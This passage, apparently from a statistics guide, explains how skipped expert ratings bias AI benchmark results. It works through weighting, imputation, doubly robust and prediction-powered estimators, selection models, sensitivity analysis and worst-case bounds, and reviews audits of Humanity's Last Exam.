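Suppose the panel consists of six specialists in topic B and 14 other experts. Four of the specialists rated the topic, averaging 0.85, and one of the other experts gave it 0.60. Each specialist who responded therefore represents 1.5 specialists, while the one other expert who responded represents all 14 in that group.

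Inverse-probability weighting applies this idea to any panel. It divides each surviving rating yᵢ by the expert's estimated response probability π̂ᵢ, and sums over the experts who rated:

μ̂ = Σ (yᵢ / π̂ᵢ) / Σ (1 / π̂ᵢ)

For topic B, this gives (4 × 1.5 × 0.85 + 14 × 0.60) / 20 = 0.675. Weighting removes more than half of the error, but B still ranks above A.

The method assumes that ratings are missing at random (MAR) given field and that every kind of expert has some chance of responding. The first assumption fails here. Weighting assigns 0.85 to the two missing specialists and 0.60 to the 13 missing outsiders, an average of 0.63, but these skippers would have averaged 0.50. If the one outsider who responded had skipped too, the second assumption would also have failed, and no weight could have made the specialists represent the rest of the panel.

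Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate can be sensitive to one rater's score. The outsider has 70% of the weight, which cuts the effective number of raters from five to about two. If she had given 0.45 instead of 0.60, the estimate for B would have been 0.57, behind A.

Analysts often cap extreme weights for this reason. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), which compares ways of filling in survey answers, sets a limit of 10. The same cap would reduce the outsider's share of the weight on topic B to 63% and raise the estimate to 0.69. The estimate would then depend less on one person, but it would also move back towards the specialists' view.

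### Predicting the missing ratings

An analyst can instead keep the surviving ratings as they are and fill each blank with a prediction m̂(xᵢ), based on what the study recorded about that expert:

μ̂ = (1/N) × [Σ yᵢ over raters + Σ m̂(xᵢ) over skippers]

If the analyst knows only each rater's field, the natural prediction for a missing rating is the average of the raters in the same field. The two missing specialists get 0.85, the 13 missing outsiders get 0.60, and the estimate is again 0.675. The two methods differ when the analyst knows more, such as how harshly each skipper rated other topics. With prediction, the analyst can use that information to estimate the missing ratings, whereas with weighting, the analyst would use it to predict who responds.

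Prediction also relies on MAR. A regression fitted to specialists will predict ratings for outsiders even if no outsider rated anything. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, warn that such predictions are extrapolations when raters and skippers differ greatly in their recorded characteristics. Weighting at least makes the problem visible, because some rater's weight becomes very large.

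Filled-in values also look like data. Someone who treated topic B's completed column as twenty real ratings would report a standard error of about 0.03. If outsiders' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.15, uncertainty about the one outsider who responded contributes about 0.1 on its own. Multiple imputation deals with this by filling the blanks M times with random draws from the plausible values and analysing each completed grid. If W is the average variance within the completed grids and V is the variance of the estimates between them, the total variance is

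W + (1 + 1/M) × V

The draws must reflect how much outsiders differ from one another, which a single outsider's rating can't show. The analyst would have to estimate that variation from other topics.

### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction for everyone and then uses weighted ratings to correct the predictions. With Rᵢ equal to 1 for experts who rated and 0 for those who skipped, it is

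μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [m̂(xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π̂ᵢ) × (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ))]

Under MAR, the estimate approaches the true value in large samples if either the predictions or the response probabilities are correct. Topic B shows how the correction works when an analyst leaves field out of the predictions, the response probabilities, or both.

| Predicted rating | Response probability | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| By field | By field | 0.675 |
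| 0.80 for everyone | By field | 0.675 |
| By field | 1 in 4 for everyone | 0.675 |
| 0.80 for everyone | 1 in 4 for everyone | 0.80 |

In the second row, the predictions are too low for the specialists who rated and too high for the outsider. The outsider's error counts 14 times, which lowers the average by 0.125. No row comes near 0.575, because double robustness protects against a badly built model but not against skips that depend on the missing rating.

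Doubly robust estimation doesn't help much either when both models are slightly wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true mean of 210, where respondents averaged 200 and nonrespondents 220. The answers were missing at random (MAR), but the analyst was given only distorted versions of the four variables that determined the answers and which of them were missing. The resulting models looked trustworthy. In one sample of 200, the prediction model explained 81% of the variation in the answers.

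Weighting with the slightly wrong probabilities produced biased and very imprecise estimates. None of the doubly robust methods they tried beat plain prediction, and they concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one". The result comes from a single artificial population, but the lesson applies to panels with very low response probabilities, such as the outsiders' 1 in 14.

### A language model's ratings as extra data

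Language models can rate every answer in a benchmark cheaply, so researchers have looked for ways to use those ratings without trusting them. In prediction-powered inference, the model rates all N items and experts rate n of them. The estimate is the model's average plus the average amount by which experts differ from it:

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum covers all the items, and the second covers those the experts rated. If a model gives 10,000 answers an average score of 3.9, and experts score 200 randomly chosen ones 0.3 lower on average than the model does, the estimate is 3.6.

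According to Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the rated items must be a random subset for the correction to work, which means the human ratings must be missing completely at random (MCAR). The analyst must also not have fitted the model to the same ratings she uses to correct it. If she has, the model's errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals are too narrow. When Song and colleagues made housing prices missing not at random, every method they tested was biased, including a plain analysis of the recorded prices.

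The method can't correct the estimate for topic B. If a language model scores the topic 0.70 and the five experts who rated it averaged 0.80, the method adds the 0.10 difference to the model's score and returns 0.80, the experts' own average. Any other model score would give the same result, because a single score for the topic contains no information about how the fifteen experts who skipped it differ from the five who rated it.

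Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, avoids the missing-data assumption by letting the investigator decide at random which items humans review. The response probabilities are then known, so the doubly robust estimate is valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly. Kim also works out how many human reviews this saves. Let n* be the number needed without a model, and let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

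n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

A study that would need 200 human reviews without a model needs only 65 if a model rates 2,000 items and R² is 0.70, or 93 if the model rates 400. However many items the model rates, the study still needs at least 200 × 0.30 = 60 human reviews. Investigators can reduce the number of reviews a little further by assigning more of them to items the model predicts poorly. In Kim's example with two groups of 500 items and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best split needs 94 reviews, compared with about 101 if both groups are sampled at the same rate.

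These guarantees apply only if the human raters review everything the investigator assigns. If physicians skip a tenth of their assigned answers, the investigator no longer knows the response probabilities. Kim also treats the human rating as the gold standard and covers only one rater per item, so it does not apply to a panel whose members disagree about an item.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for raters who opt out or drop out. They prompt a language model to rate as a person with given characteristics would, and use that "persona" rating as one input when predicting human ratings. They then weight the prediction errors to account for who responded and for differences between the test data and the intended users. The method assumes that ratings are missing at random (MAR). The chance that a rating is given may depend on recorded traits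 of the rater and the content, but among people with the same traits, those who respond and those who don't must rate the same content alike.

They tested it on fully synthetic data, on 1,000 conversations from the PRISM dataset with GPT-5 standing in for the human raters, and on conversations from the DICES safety dataset with real human ratings. They simulated the dropouts, so they knew the true mean in each case. The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true mean, averaged over the test conditions.

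| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recalibrated prediction-powered inference (assumes MCAR) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, directly estimated weights | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Standard weights are a ratio of two separately estimated quantities, which is unstable when the content is text. Estimating the ratio directly accounted for most of the improvement on DICES. A poor correction can do much more harm than no correction. On PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, weighting without predictions missed the true mean by about 25 points, compared with 1.3 for the uncorrected average.

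### Clustered ratings and rankings

The formulas so far treat ratings as independent, but one physician's 5,000 ratings all reflect her habits. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study the doubly robust estimator for data clustered in this way. They add up the errors within each cluster before squaring them, so errors in the same direction widen the confidence interval.

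Researchers used 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees in the OpenAssistant dataset, each with human scores for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They deleted scores at rates that depended on the message, its role and its language. The averages of the remaining scores were biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the true values. For humour, the confidence interval that treated messages as independent still missed the true average, but the cluster-robust interval contained it.

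Zeng and colleagues assume that data are missing at random (MAR), and they deleted data in a way that satisfied this assumption, so their experiment doesn't test what happens when it fails. They also cover a version in which whether a value is missing may depend on everything recorded earlier in the conversation. In a panel, this could account for experts who start skipping items after a run of difficult ones.

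Their theory requires many clusters, and the square of the largest cluster's size must be small compared with the total number of ratings. In MedQADE, the nine primary physicians received about 5,000 answers each, or about 45,000 in all. The square of 5,000 is 25 million, so the theory does not show that intervals treating each physician as a cluster are reliable.

Some studies ask which of two answers is better instead of asking for scores. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, estimate rankings from such comparisons without assuming a particular formula for how people choose. One of their rankings uses Borda scores. With K models, model j's score is its average chance of beating each of the others:

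Borda score of j = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ P(j beats k)

One method predicts the preferences people would have expressed, then corrects the predictions with the recorded preferences, giving more weight to pairs that people rarely compared. The predictions can use a language model's verdict as one input. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the 95% intervals for Borda scores contained the true values 94% of the time with the correction and 17% without it. The correction also cut the estimation error from 0.38 to 0.15. For Bradley–Terry scores, another common type, the corrected intervals contained the true values only 85% to 90% of the time, short of the 95% target.

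Frauen and colleagues then ranked 20 models using 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The order largely matched an earlier ranking, but they had no known correct ranking to check it against. They assume MAR and that every comparison had some chance of being observed. They acknowledge that their correction can't remove the bias that arises if MAR fails, and suggest adapting bounds to rankings.

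### Modelling skipping and rating together

James Heckman's 1979 selection model lets skipping depend on the missing rating. It has one equation for the rating and another for the decision to respond:

rating = xβ + ε

the expert responds if zγ + u > 0

The unexplained parts, ε and u, follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. If they are, experts with an unusually high opinion of the item are also unusually likely (or unlikely) to rate it. The average among those who respond is then

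xβ + c × λ(zγ)

λ is the inverse Mills ratio, the height of the standard normal curve at zγ divided by the area under the curve to the left of zγ. It is large when few people respond and shrinks towards zero as the response rate approaches 100%. The constant c measures how strongly opinion and response are related.

To separate c from the other terms, z should include something that affects skipping but not opinion. A randomised payment would do. In the earlier example of such a payment, 40% of unpaid experts rated an area, averaging 4.0, and 70% of paid experts did, averaging 3.7. For those response rates, λ is 0.97 and 0.50. If μ is the whole panel's mean, then

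4.0 = μ + 0.97c and 3.7 = μ + 0.50c

The solution is c = 0.64 and μ = 3.38, which implies that the 30% who skip even when paid would have averaged about 2.6. Nobody observed those experts' ratings, so the 2.6 depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. If their views matched those of the experts who responded only when paid, who averaged 3.3, the panel's mean would be 3.58 rather than 3.38. The recorded ratings fit both possibilities equally well.

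Topic B has no such variable, so the model must estimate three unknowns (each field's true mean and c) from two field averages. Using field itself would require the false assumption that specialists respond more than outsiders but hold the same opinions. The model would then estimate the panel's mean at 0.95, which is much further from the truth than the plain average of 0.80. Outsiders responded less and gave a lower rating, so under that assumption the model would infer that skippers like the topic more than raters do.

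The selection model replaces MAR's assumption about skipping with two others, so it is not simply a weaker version of MAR. It assumes that a distribution has a particular shape and that some variable affects only skipping. The second assumption is easy to defend when that variable is a randomised payment.

### Assuming a gap between raters and skippers

A sensitivity analysis makes the unknown quantity explicit. It rearranges the earlier bias formula, with k for the skip rate and δ for how far the skippers' average would fall below the raters' average:

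μ = ȳᵣ − k × δ

The analyst tries a range of values for δ to find where her conclusion changes. The results below assume that the gap is the same for both topics.

| Assumed gap | Topic A | Topic B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.725 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.575 | B |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.50 | A |

The order reverses once the gap exceeds about 0.31. Judging whether such a gap is plausible requires knowledge from outside the calculation. The difference between specialists and the outsider who rated topic B is 0.25, so 0.31 might look rather large.

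After weighting by field, however, a much smaller gap is enough to reverse the ranking. B's estimate starts at 0.675 instead of 0.80, and δ now means the difference between raters and skippers within the same field. If A's average stays at 0.60, A overtakes B once δ passes about 0.12. Reporting only the first calculation would make B's lead look much more robust than it is.

Using one gap for both topics is also an assumption. The real gaps are 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B. With an equal gap of 0.30, B still leads by 0.005, but with the real gaps, A leads by 0.015. If the gaps can differ, A leads whenever 0.75 times B's gap minus 0.10 times A's gap is more than 0.20. A funder can ask people who know both fields whether gaps that meet this condition are likely.

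For more complicated models, Zeng and colleagues point to a method by Cinelli and Hazlett. It calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both skipping and the ratings to overturn a result, and compares that strength with that of the factors the study recorded. For instance, an analyst might find that a factor half as influential as specialty would overturn the result.

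### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who isn't willing to assume anything about the skippers can still use the ends of the rating scale. The lowest possible mean fills every blank with the minimum score, and the highest fills every blank with the maximum:

(1 − k) × ȳᵣ + k × minimum ≤ μ ≤ (1 − k) × ȳᵣ + k × maximum

The range is as wide as the scale multiplied by the skip rate.

| Topic | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
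|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The ranges overlap, so the ratings alone don't determine which topic the panel prefers. If 17 experts had rated B and still averaged 0.80, B's mean across the whole panel would have been at least 0.68, which would have been enough to determine the preference.

According to Manski, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. He argues that researchers who get wide bounds should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. He is especially critical of the assumption that data are missing at random (MAR), which he thinks is rarely credible unless somebody randomised which data went missing.

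Both have a point about topic B. A range from 0.20 to 0.95 is too wide to be much use to a funder. But it shows that every estimate placing B ahead does so only because of an assumption about the fifteen missing ratings, which can be easy to overlook when the estimates are more precise.

As with selection bias, recruiting more experts of the same kind won't help, because the range depends on the skip rate, not the panel's size. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that such problems remain unless researchers collect a better type of data, such as data with fewer gaps.

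Knowing why cells are blank can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this to HIV tests in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection unrelated to infection. If a computer fault had caused five of topic B's fifteen blanks, the analyst could leave out those five experts, and the range would shrink to between 0.27 and 0.93.

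Bounds are much wider in some studies than in others. In the survey of AI research priorities, the top-ranked area averaged 5.00 for importance, but only three of the 53 respondents rated it, so the average for all 53 could be anything from 1.2 to 5. The bounds on Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MedQADE are much narrower. If the existing labels are correct, its accuracy with the missing labels included could range from 75.1% to 76.2% on the easiest questions and from 43.8% to 51.3% on the hardest.

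### When a language model's rating can fill a gap

Suppose experts judge 800 of 1,000 AI answers, passing 600 and failing 200, and skip the other 200. A language model judges all 1,000. It passes 90% of the answers the experts passed, 30% of those they failed, and 90 of the 200 they skipped. There are several ways to use that last figure to correct the experts' pass rate.

| Assumption about the skipped answers | Passes among them | Share of all answers that pass |
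|---|---|---|
| They resemble the judged answers | 150 | 75% |
| Experts would agree with the model every time | 90 | 69% |
| Experts would agree with the model as often as they did on judged answers (MAR) | 114 | 71% |
| The model makes the same errors on answers of the same true quality | 50 | 65% |
| None | 0 to 200 | 60% to 80% |

The third row is based on how often experts passed answers that the model had passed or failed. Experts passed 90% of the 600 judged answers that the model passed and 30% of the 200 that it failed. Applying those rates to the skipped answers gives 114 passes. If experts skip mainly when they would have given a fail, this figure is too high, because the rates come only from answers they were willing to judge.

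The fourth row starts from the experts' verdict instead. The model passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it passes 90 of the 200 skipped answers. If x of the skipped answers are good, then 0.9x + 0.3(200 − x) = 90, so x is 50. This estimate holds however reluctant the experts are to give a fail, as long as their reluctance is unrelated to the model's verdict among answers with the same true verdict.

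Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, build their method on this second assumption. They call a measurement that satisfies it a weak shadow variable. For pass-or-fail verdicts, an informative model can identify a single value, as here. For ratings from 1 to 5, it usually narrows the worst-case bounds. The model can be inaccurate or biased because the calculation accounts for its errors on the judged answers. A model that guessed at random would leave the bounds unchanged.

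They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com that human annotators had already rated for satisfaction. Language models prompted to act as customers determined which ratings would go missing, and other prompts produced the measurements. Without those measurements, the worst-case range averaged 2.05 points on the five-point scale. With them, it averaged 0.23, and its midpoint was within 0.06 of the true mean on average. That error was about 41% lower than that of classical methods for data missing not at random (MNAR).

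Asking the model to imagine the particular customer could improve its predictions of ratings, but those predictions also reflected traits that affected whether the customer responded. Chen and colleagues got the narrowest ranges from impersonal, factual questions, such as whether the conversation had resolved the problem. An equivalent question for a medical panel would be whether the answer states the correct dose, rather than how a cautious neurologist would rate it.

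These results are promising but come from a fairly easy test. About 91% of the human ratings were 3 or 4, and the gaps came from simulated customers. Experts may behave differently. Physicians, for example, may skip rambling answers, and a model may mark down the same answers for style. The model's verdict would then be related to skipping even among answers of equal quality. Recording style separately would help. Chen and colleagues also provide a sensitivity analysis that widens the range as the assumption weakens.

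A model fitted to the surviving ratings is weaker because it is trained only on items that experts chose to rate, and its predictions for skipped items carry the same selection bias. If researchers train one on the ratings of the five experts who rated topic B, with no information about the experts, it will predict about 0.80 for everybody. If they add each expert's field, it can do no better than the 0.675 from weighting. Even thousands of predictions from such a model are not independent support for the raters' view, though they may look like it, because they all derive from the same ratings.

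Accuracy on held-out ratings can't show how well a model predicts ratings that an expert would have refused to give. *Marformer* (2026) presents a model that predicts missing human ratings from sparse human ratings and complete language-model ratings. In one of its datasets, at most three of 24 human judges rated each conversation. The evaluation scores predictions only against ratings that judges gave, because no other direct comparison is available.

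High predictive accuracy also doesn't guarantee good imputations. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) filled in more than five million answers across four US opinion surveys and found that common measures of prediction were poor guides to the quality of the imputations. A good imputation has to preserve uncertainty as well as come close on average. If a model gives all 13 missing outsiders on topic B the same 0.60, the imputed ratings show no disagreement among them, even though 12 might have disagreed with the thirteenth.

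## Which benchmark claims the surviving ratings support

An accurate benchmark score may not support the claim a team makes from it. If experts label 400 medical answers and a model's verdicts match 360 of the labels, the model scores 90%. Whether it would be as accurate on medical answers in general depends partly on which answers the experts skipped.

Test researchers define validity as the support that evidence gives to an interpretation of a score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language model benchmarks establish validity. Their 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles from leading conferences, each presenting a benchmark. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark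 makers to choose items that represent the whole range of tasks and to acknowledge anything they have left out. Items that raters skipped are easy to forget when acknowledging omissions, because the makers intended to include them.

### From a rating to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument from a score to its use, in which each step needs its own support. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to check medical answers, and one system scores 90% on a benchmark.

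| Step | What somebody infers | How skipping can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The labels are right, so 90% is a fair mark | Some labels come from a single willing expert |
| Generalisation | The system would score about 90% with other items and experts of the same kind | Experts skipped the hard items, or only one group rated them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on the hospital's own cases | The skipped topics are common in that hospital |
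| Use | The hospital should rely on it | Staff use it on topics that have no labels |

Skipping usually does the most harm to claims that generalise beyond the rated items. Even if a team samples items carefully, the rated set can become unbalanced when experts choose which items to rate.

Comparing scores across benchmarks may not reveal selective skipping. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two long-standing checks. Scores on different tests of one ability should correlate (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). But if the same neurologists label two neurology benchmarks and skip the epilepsy items in both, the scores may correlate strongly even though neither set measures performance on epilepsy.

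### "Experts prefer X to Y"

Suppose a company shows 1,000 doctors two answers to the same question, one from assistant X and one from assistant Y. Of the 600 who state a preference, 360 choose X (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 64%), and the company announces that doctors prefer X.

The other 400 skipped because X recommended a drug combination that worried them and they had no time to look it up. If they had chosen, 300 of them would have picked Y, and Y would have won by 540 to 460. The confidence interval did not reflect this bias because it accounts only for chance.

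The company's claim is true of all 1,000 doctors only if more than 140 of the 400 skippers (35%) prefer X. The company can publish that threshold without knowing what the skippers prefer. It can also make the weaker but correct claim that 36% of the doctors chose X, 24% chose Y and 40% chose neither.

### "Experts agree"

A benchmark can claim an agreement rate for its whole panel only if the missing pairs of ratings would agree about as often as the recorded pairs. Suppose six economists judge whether 100 AI answers about economic policy are sound. Four of them trained in the same department and judge every answer. The other two skip 60 answers that assume that department's favourite theory. Any two economists who judge the same answer agree 95% of the time, so the team reports 95% agreement among six economists, although only the four who trained together judged those 60 answers.

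If the two outsiders had judged the 60 answers they skipped, each would have agreed with each of the other four economists only 30% of the time. Eight of the 15 possible pairs consist of an outsider and one of those four, so agreement across all pairs would have been 60% on the skipped answers and 74% on all 100. The team could still report 95% agreement between economists who judged the same answers, provided it adds that four people from one department supplied every judgement on 60 of the 100 answers.

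Agreement results often cover only part of what a study had reviewed. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) had outside specialists in fields such as psychology and communication review its measures of how AI affects people. Only four measures had several reviewers for the same conversations, so the agreement analysis was limited to those four.

Bean and colleagues drew 46 of their 445 articles at random for a second review. The mean chance-corrected agreement was 0.524, which is modest. Because the draw was random, this figure is a fair estimate for the whole collection, which makes it more useful than a higher figure from articles that two reviewers both chose to read.

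### "The model matches experts"

Suppose a panel of lawyers judges 450 of 600 AI summaries of contracts and skips the other 150 because they involve tax law. A model agrees with the majority on 90% of the 450, as does the average lawyer. A tax lawyer later labels the skipped summaries, and the model agrees with her on only 60% of them. Its agreement over all 600 is therefore 82.5%.

To replace the panel, the model has to match competent experts on the skipped summaries as well. It also matters that the model rated the tax summaries, which the lawyers knew to skip. The original result supports using the model for the kinds of summary the panel was willing to judge and a tax lawyer for the rest.

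### "The model has reached the human ceiling"

Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4% included a comparison with human performance. If the people taking the test can skip questions, their score depends heavily on how the organisers treat the blanks.

Suppose ten specialists take an exam of 200 questions. Each skips 50 questions outside their field and gets 92% of the others right. The organisers mark blanks as wrong, so the specialists average 69%. A model scores 72%, and the organisers report that it has passed the human ceiling.

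If the specialists had guessed on the questions they skipped and got 40% of them right, their average would have been 79%. If every question fell within at least one specialist's expertise, the ten working together could have reached about 92%. The model beats only the specialists' actual average, which includes the blanks, and it does so because the scoring does not penalise wrong guesses.

To support a claim about what individual experts can do, the organisers need the guesses those experts would have made on the questions they skipped. A claim about what the profession can do requires an answer to each question from someone in the right field. If the organisers have neither, they can say only that the model beat specialists who were allowed to leave questions blank and lost marks for doing so.

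### "Performance holds across topics"

A model can look equally good on two topics because experts removed its weak spots from one of them.

| | Heart | Nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Items planned | 200 | 200 |
| Items with a label | 196 | 140 |
| Model's accuracy on labelled items | 85% | 84% |
| Its accuracy on the rest, if someone could label them | 50% | 50% |
| Its accuracy on all planned items | 84% | 74% |

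The published results would include only the first three rows. For the claim of similar accuracy across topics to hold, the share of items lost, multiplied by how much worse the model does on them than on the remaining items, must be about the same in each topic. Here the product is less than one percentage point for the heart and about ten for the nervous system. The surviving ratings therefore support only a claim of similar accuracy on the remaining items, which are 98% of the heart items and 70% of the nervous-system items.

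Some topics may have had no suitable judge. Philipp and colleagues note that they did not choose MedQADE's physicians to represent every specialty, so consistent scores on MedQADE would not establish consistency across medicine.

### When an item should leave

Some items have no label because they are faulty. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, a practising physician reviewed samples from four widely used sets of questions. One question depended on a missing photograph, another on a missing heart trace, and a third on a missing summary. No panel could answer these, and removing them makes the score more accurate.

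Whether other questions can be understood depends on who reads them. One question in the samples begins "Sho structured primi gravida has height less than", followed by four heights. The physician wrote that the reviewers could not understand it. It is probably a garbled version of "short-statured primigravida", meaning a short woman in her first pregnancy, and an obstetrician might have recognised it. On another question, about when "Blockers" are indicated, the physician correctly guessed that the author meant beta-blockers. Both questions need rewording, but they may be fixable.

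Teams can check why their items lack labels by giving a random sample of 20 to specialists from outside the panel. If the specialists can settle 15, the panel probably lacked the expertise, and dropping the items would make the test narrower and probably easier, if the model also does poorly on them. If the specialists can settle only two and can explain what is wrong with the others, dropping most of the items is justified.

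When experts don't reach a consensus on an item, it is hard to tell whether the question is ambiguous or is clear but divides the field. Neither kind belongs in a test with one correct answer per question. But a team that removes the disputed questions should no longer describe the test as covering the whole field, because it now covers only the settled part.

### How reviewers checked Humanity's Last Exam

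Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled from nearly 1,000 contributors. Reviewers saw only questions that had stumped several leading AI models. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met this requirement.

That filter favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that solves such a question correctly appears to have failed it. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and the filter passes all of these and 15% of the rest. It then passes 19% of all submissions, about the same share as in the real exam, and 26% of the questions it passes have wrong reference answers.

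The human reviewers therefore had an unusually hard job. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, say that reviewers chose submissions in their own field and that each submission received one to three reviews. Reviewers could score a submission "Unsure", and they didn't have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, which must rule out a proper check of many questions at this level.

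An approval therefore meant that someone in the field had chosen to review the question and thought it looked suitable. Such approvals support the claim that experts reviewed the questions, but not that they verified the answers.

### What the audits found

Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the exam on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Their figure is 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed.

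The research organisation FutureHouse reached a higher figure in 2025. It used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to compare biology and chemistry answers with the published literature, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The figures measure somewhat different things, because an expert can disagree with a correct answer and an answer can be misleading without being wrong. Still, if 29% of the reference answers in a subject were wrong, someone who knew the subject perfectly would score 71%. Scale Labs itself now refers to a "noise ceiling" on the original exam.

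In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and the team's own specialists made the final decisions.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes questions that only needed a better explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so it is not an error rate for the scored answers. But more than a quarter of the exam remained unresolved after a much more thorough review than the original one.

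Correcting the questions raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On questions where the wording or the reference answer had been wrong, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. For every model, the overall gain was about a quarter of the gain on those questions, as one would expect if the whole rise came from correcting about a quarter of the test. So the scores seem to have improved because the team fixed errors rather than because it removed hard questions.

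The corrections may slightly favour the models. A question that several strong models failed could trigger another expert review, and models also suggested repairs. Experts were less likely to notice an error that the models shared with the original answer. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but doesn't rule it out.

Seven models have published scores on both versions, and their order was the same after correction, except that two were no longer tied. The original exam's scores therefore seem more reliable for ranking these models than for estimating how many of the questions each could answer.

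### Does leaving out a sound question do any harm?

Zhai and colleagues accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They reason that including a flawed question distorts the measurement, while leaving out a sound one mainly reduces coverage and adds no measurement error.

That is right for the accepted questions alone, but it can fail for the whole exam if some subjects lose more questions than others. Suppose an exam has 60 mathematics questions and 40 humanities questions, all of them sound, and auditors leave out 30 of the humanities questions because they can't verify the answers.

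| Model | Mathematics | Humanities | All 100 questions | The 70 that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 40% | 58% | 66% |
| Q | 55% | 65% | 59% | 56% |

Removing sound questions puts P ten points ahead of a model that had narrowly beaten it. (The table assumes that each model does equally well on the humanities questions that stay and those that go.)

The uncertain questions in the real audit are also unevenly spread across subjects. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and put questions from harder-to-verify fields in the uncertain group. Among questions that did not pass unchanged, more than 92% in mathematics and in biology and medicine had a valid problem statement. The share was 30% in physics and 22% to 27% in engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the remaining subjects. Most of the other problem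 statements in those subjects were uncertain rather than demonstrably wrong.

A test made only from the accepted questions would therefore lean towards subjects where experts can settle an answer. Zhai and colleagues publish the uncertain questions separately and note why each is uncertain and what expertise is needed to resolve it. Other researchers can then resolve these questions or calculate scores with and without them.

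### What the newer versions changed

The exam's makers have revised it too. In April 2025, Scale Labs announced that it had removed errors the public had correctly reported. The makers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, and filled some of the gaps from a backup pool. Unlike the reported errors, the searchable questions could be sound. Removing them made the exam harder for models with a search engine and narrowed it to knowledge that a quick search won't find.

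A version called HLE-Rolling, dated September 17, 2026, contains a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts. Its makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions lower them, so a model could get the same score on both versions even though much of the test had changed. The makers could measure the two effects separately by publishing each model's score after the corrections but before the replacements.

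HLE-Diamond is smaller, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. The equal split makes the score easy to interpret, but a model that is better at one kind of question could score differently on Diamond and on the original exam even if every reference answer in both were correct. Diamond contributes 10% of an overall index of model ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

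### What a study should report

Readers can judge most of these claims if a study reports six things. The second column gives each one for the invented grid of five physicians, using the same passing rule as before (an answer passes if more than half of its raters give it at least 4).

| What to report | The five physicians |
|---|---|
| The target quantity | The correct verdict on each answer |
| The wording of the skip option | "Skip", with no reason requested |
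| Skip rates by topic and by expert | Neurology 4 of 15, cardiology 0 of 14; one skip each by A, C, D and E, none by B |
| The number of ratings per item | Five for H1 and N3; four for H2, H3 and N2; two for N1 |
| The effective number of raters | 4.97 overall, 4.84 for neurology |
| Results under at least two assumptions about skippers | One of three neurology answers passes if every skipped rating was a fail, two of three if every one was a pass |

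No single row is enough. The effective number of raters is almost five, even though only two people rated N1. The number of ratings per item shows this, but it doesn't show that both raters were neurologists, so a larger study should also report skip rates by field.

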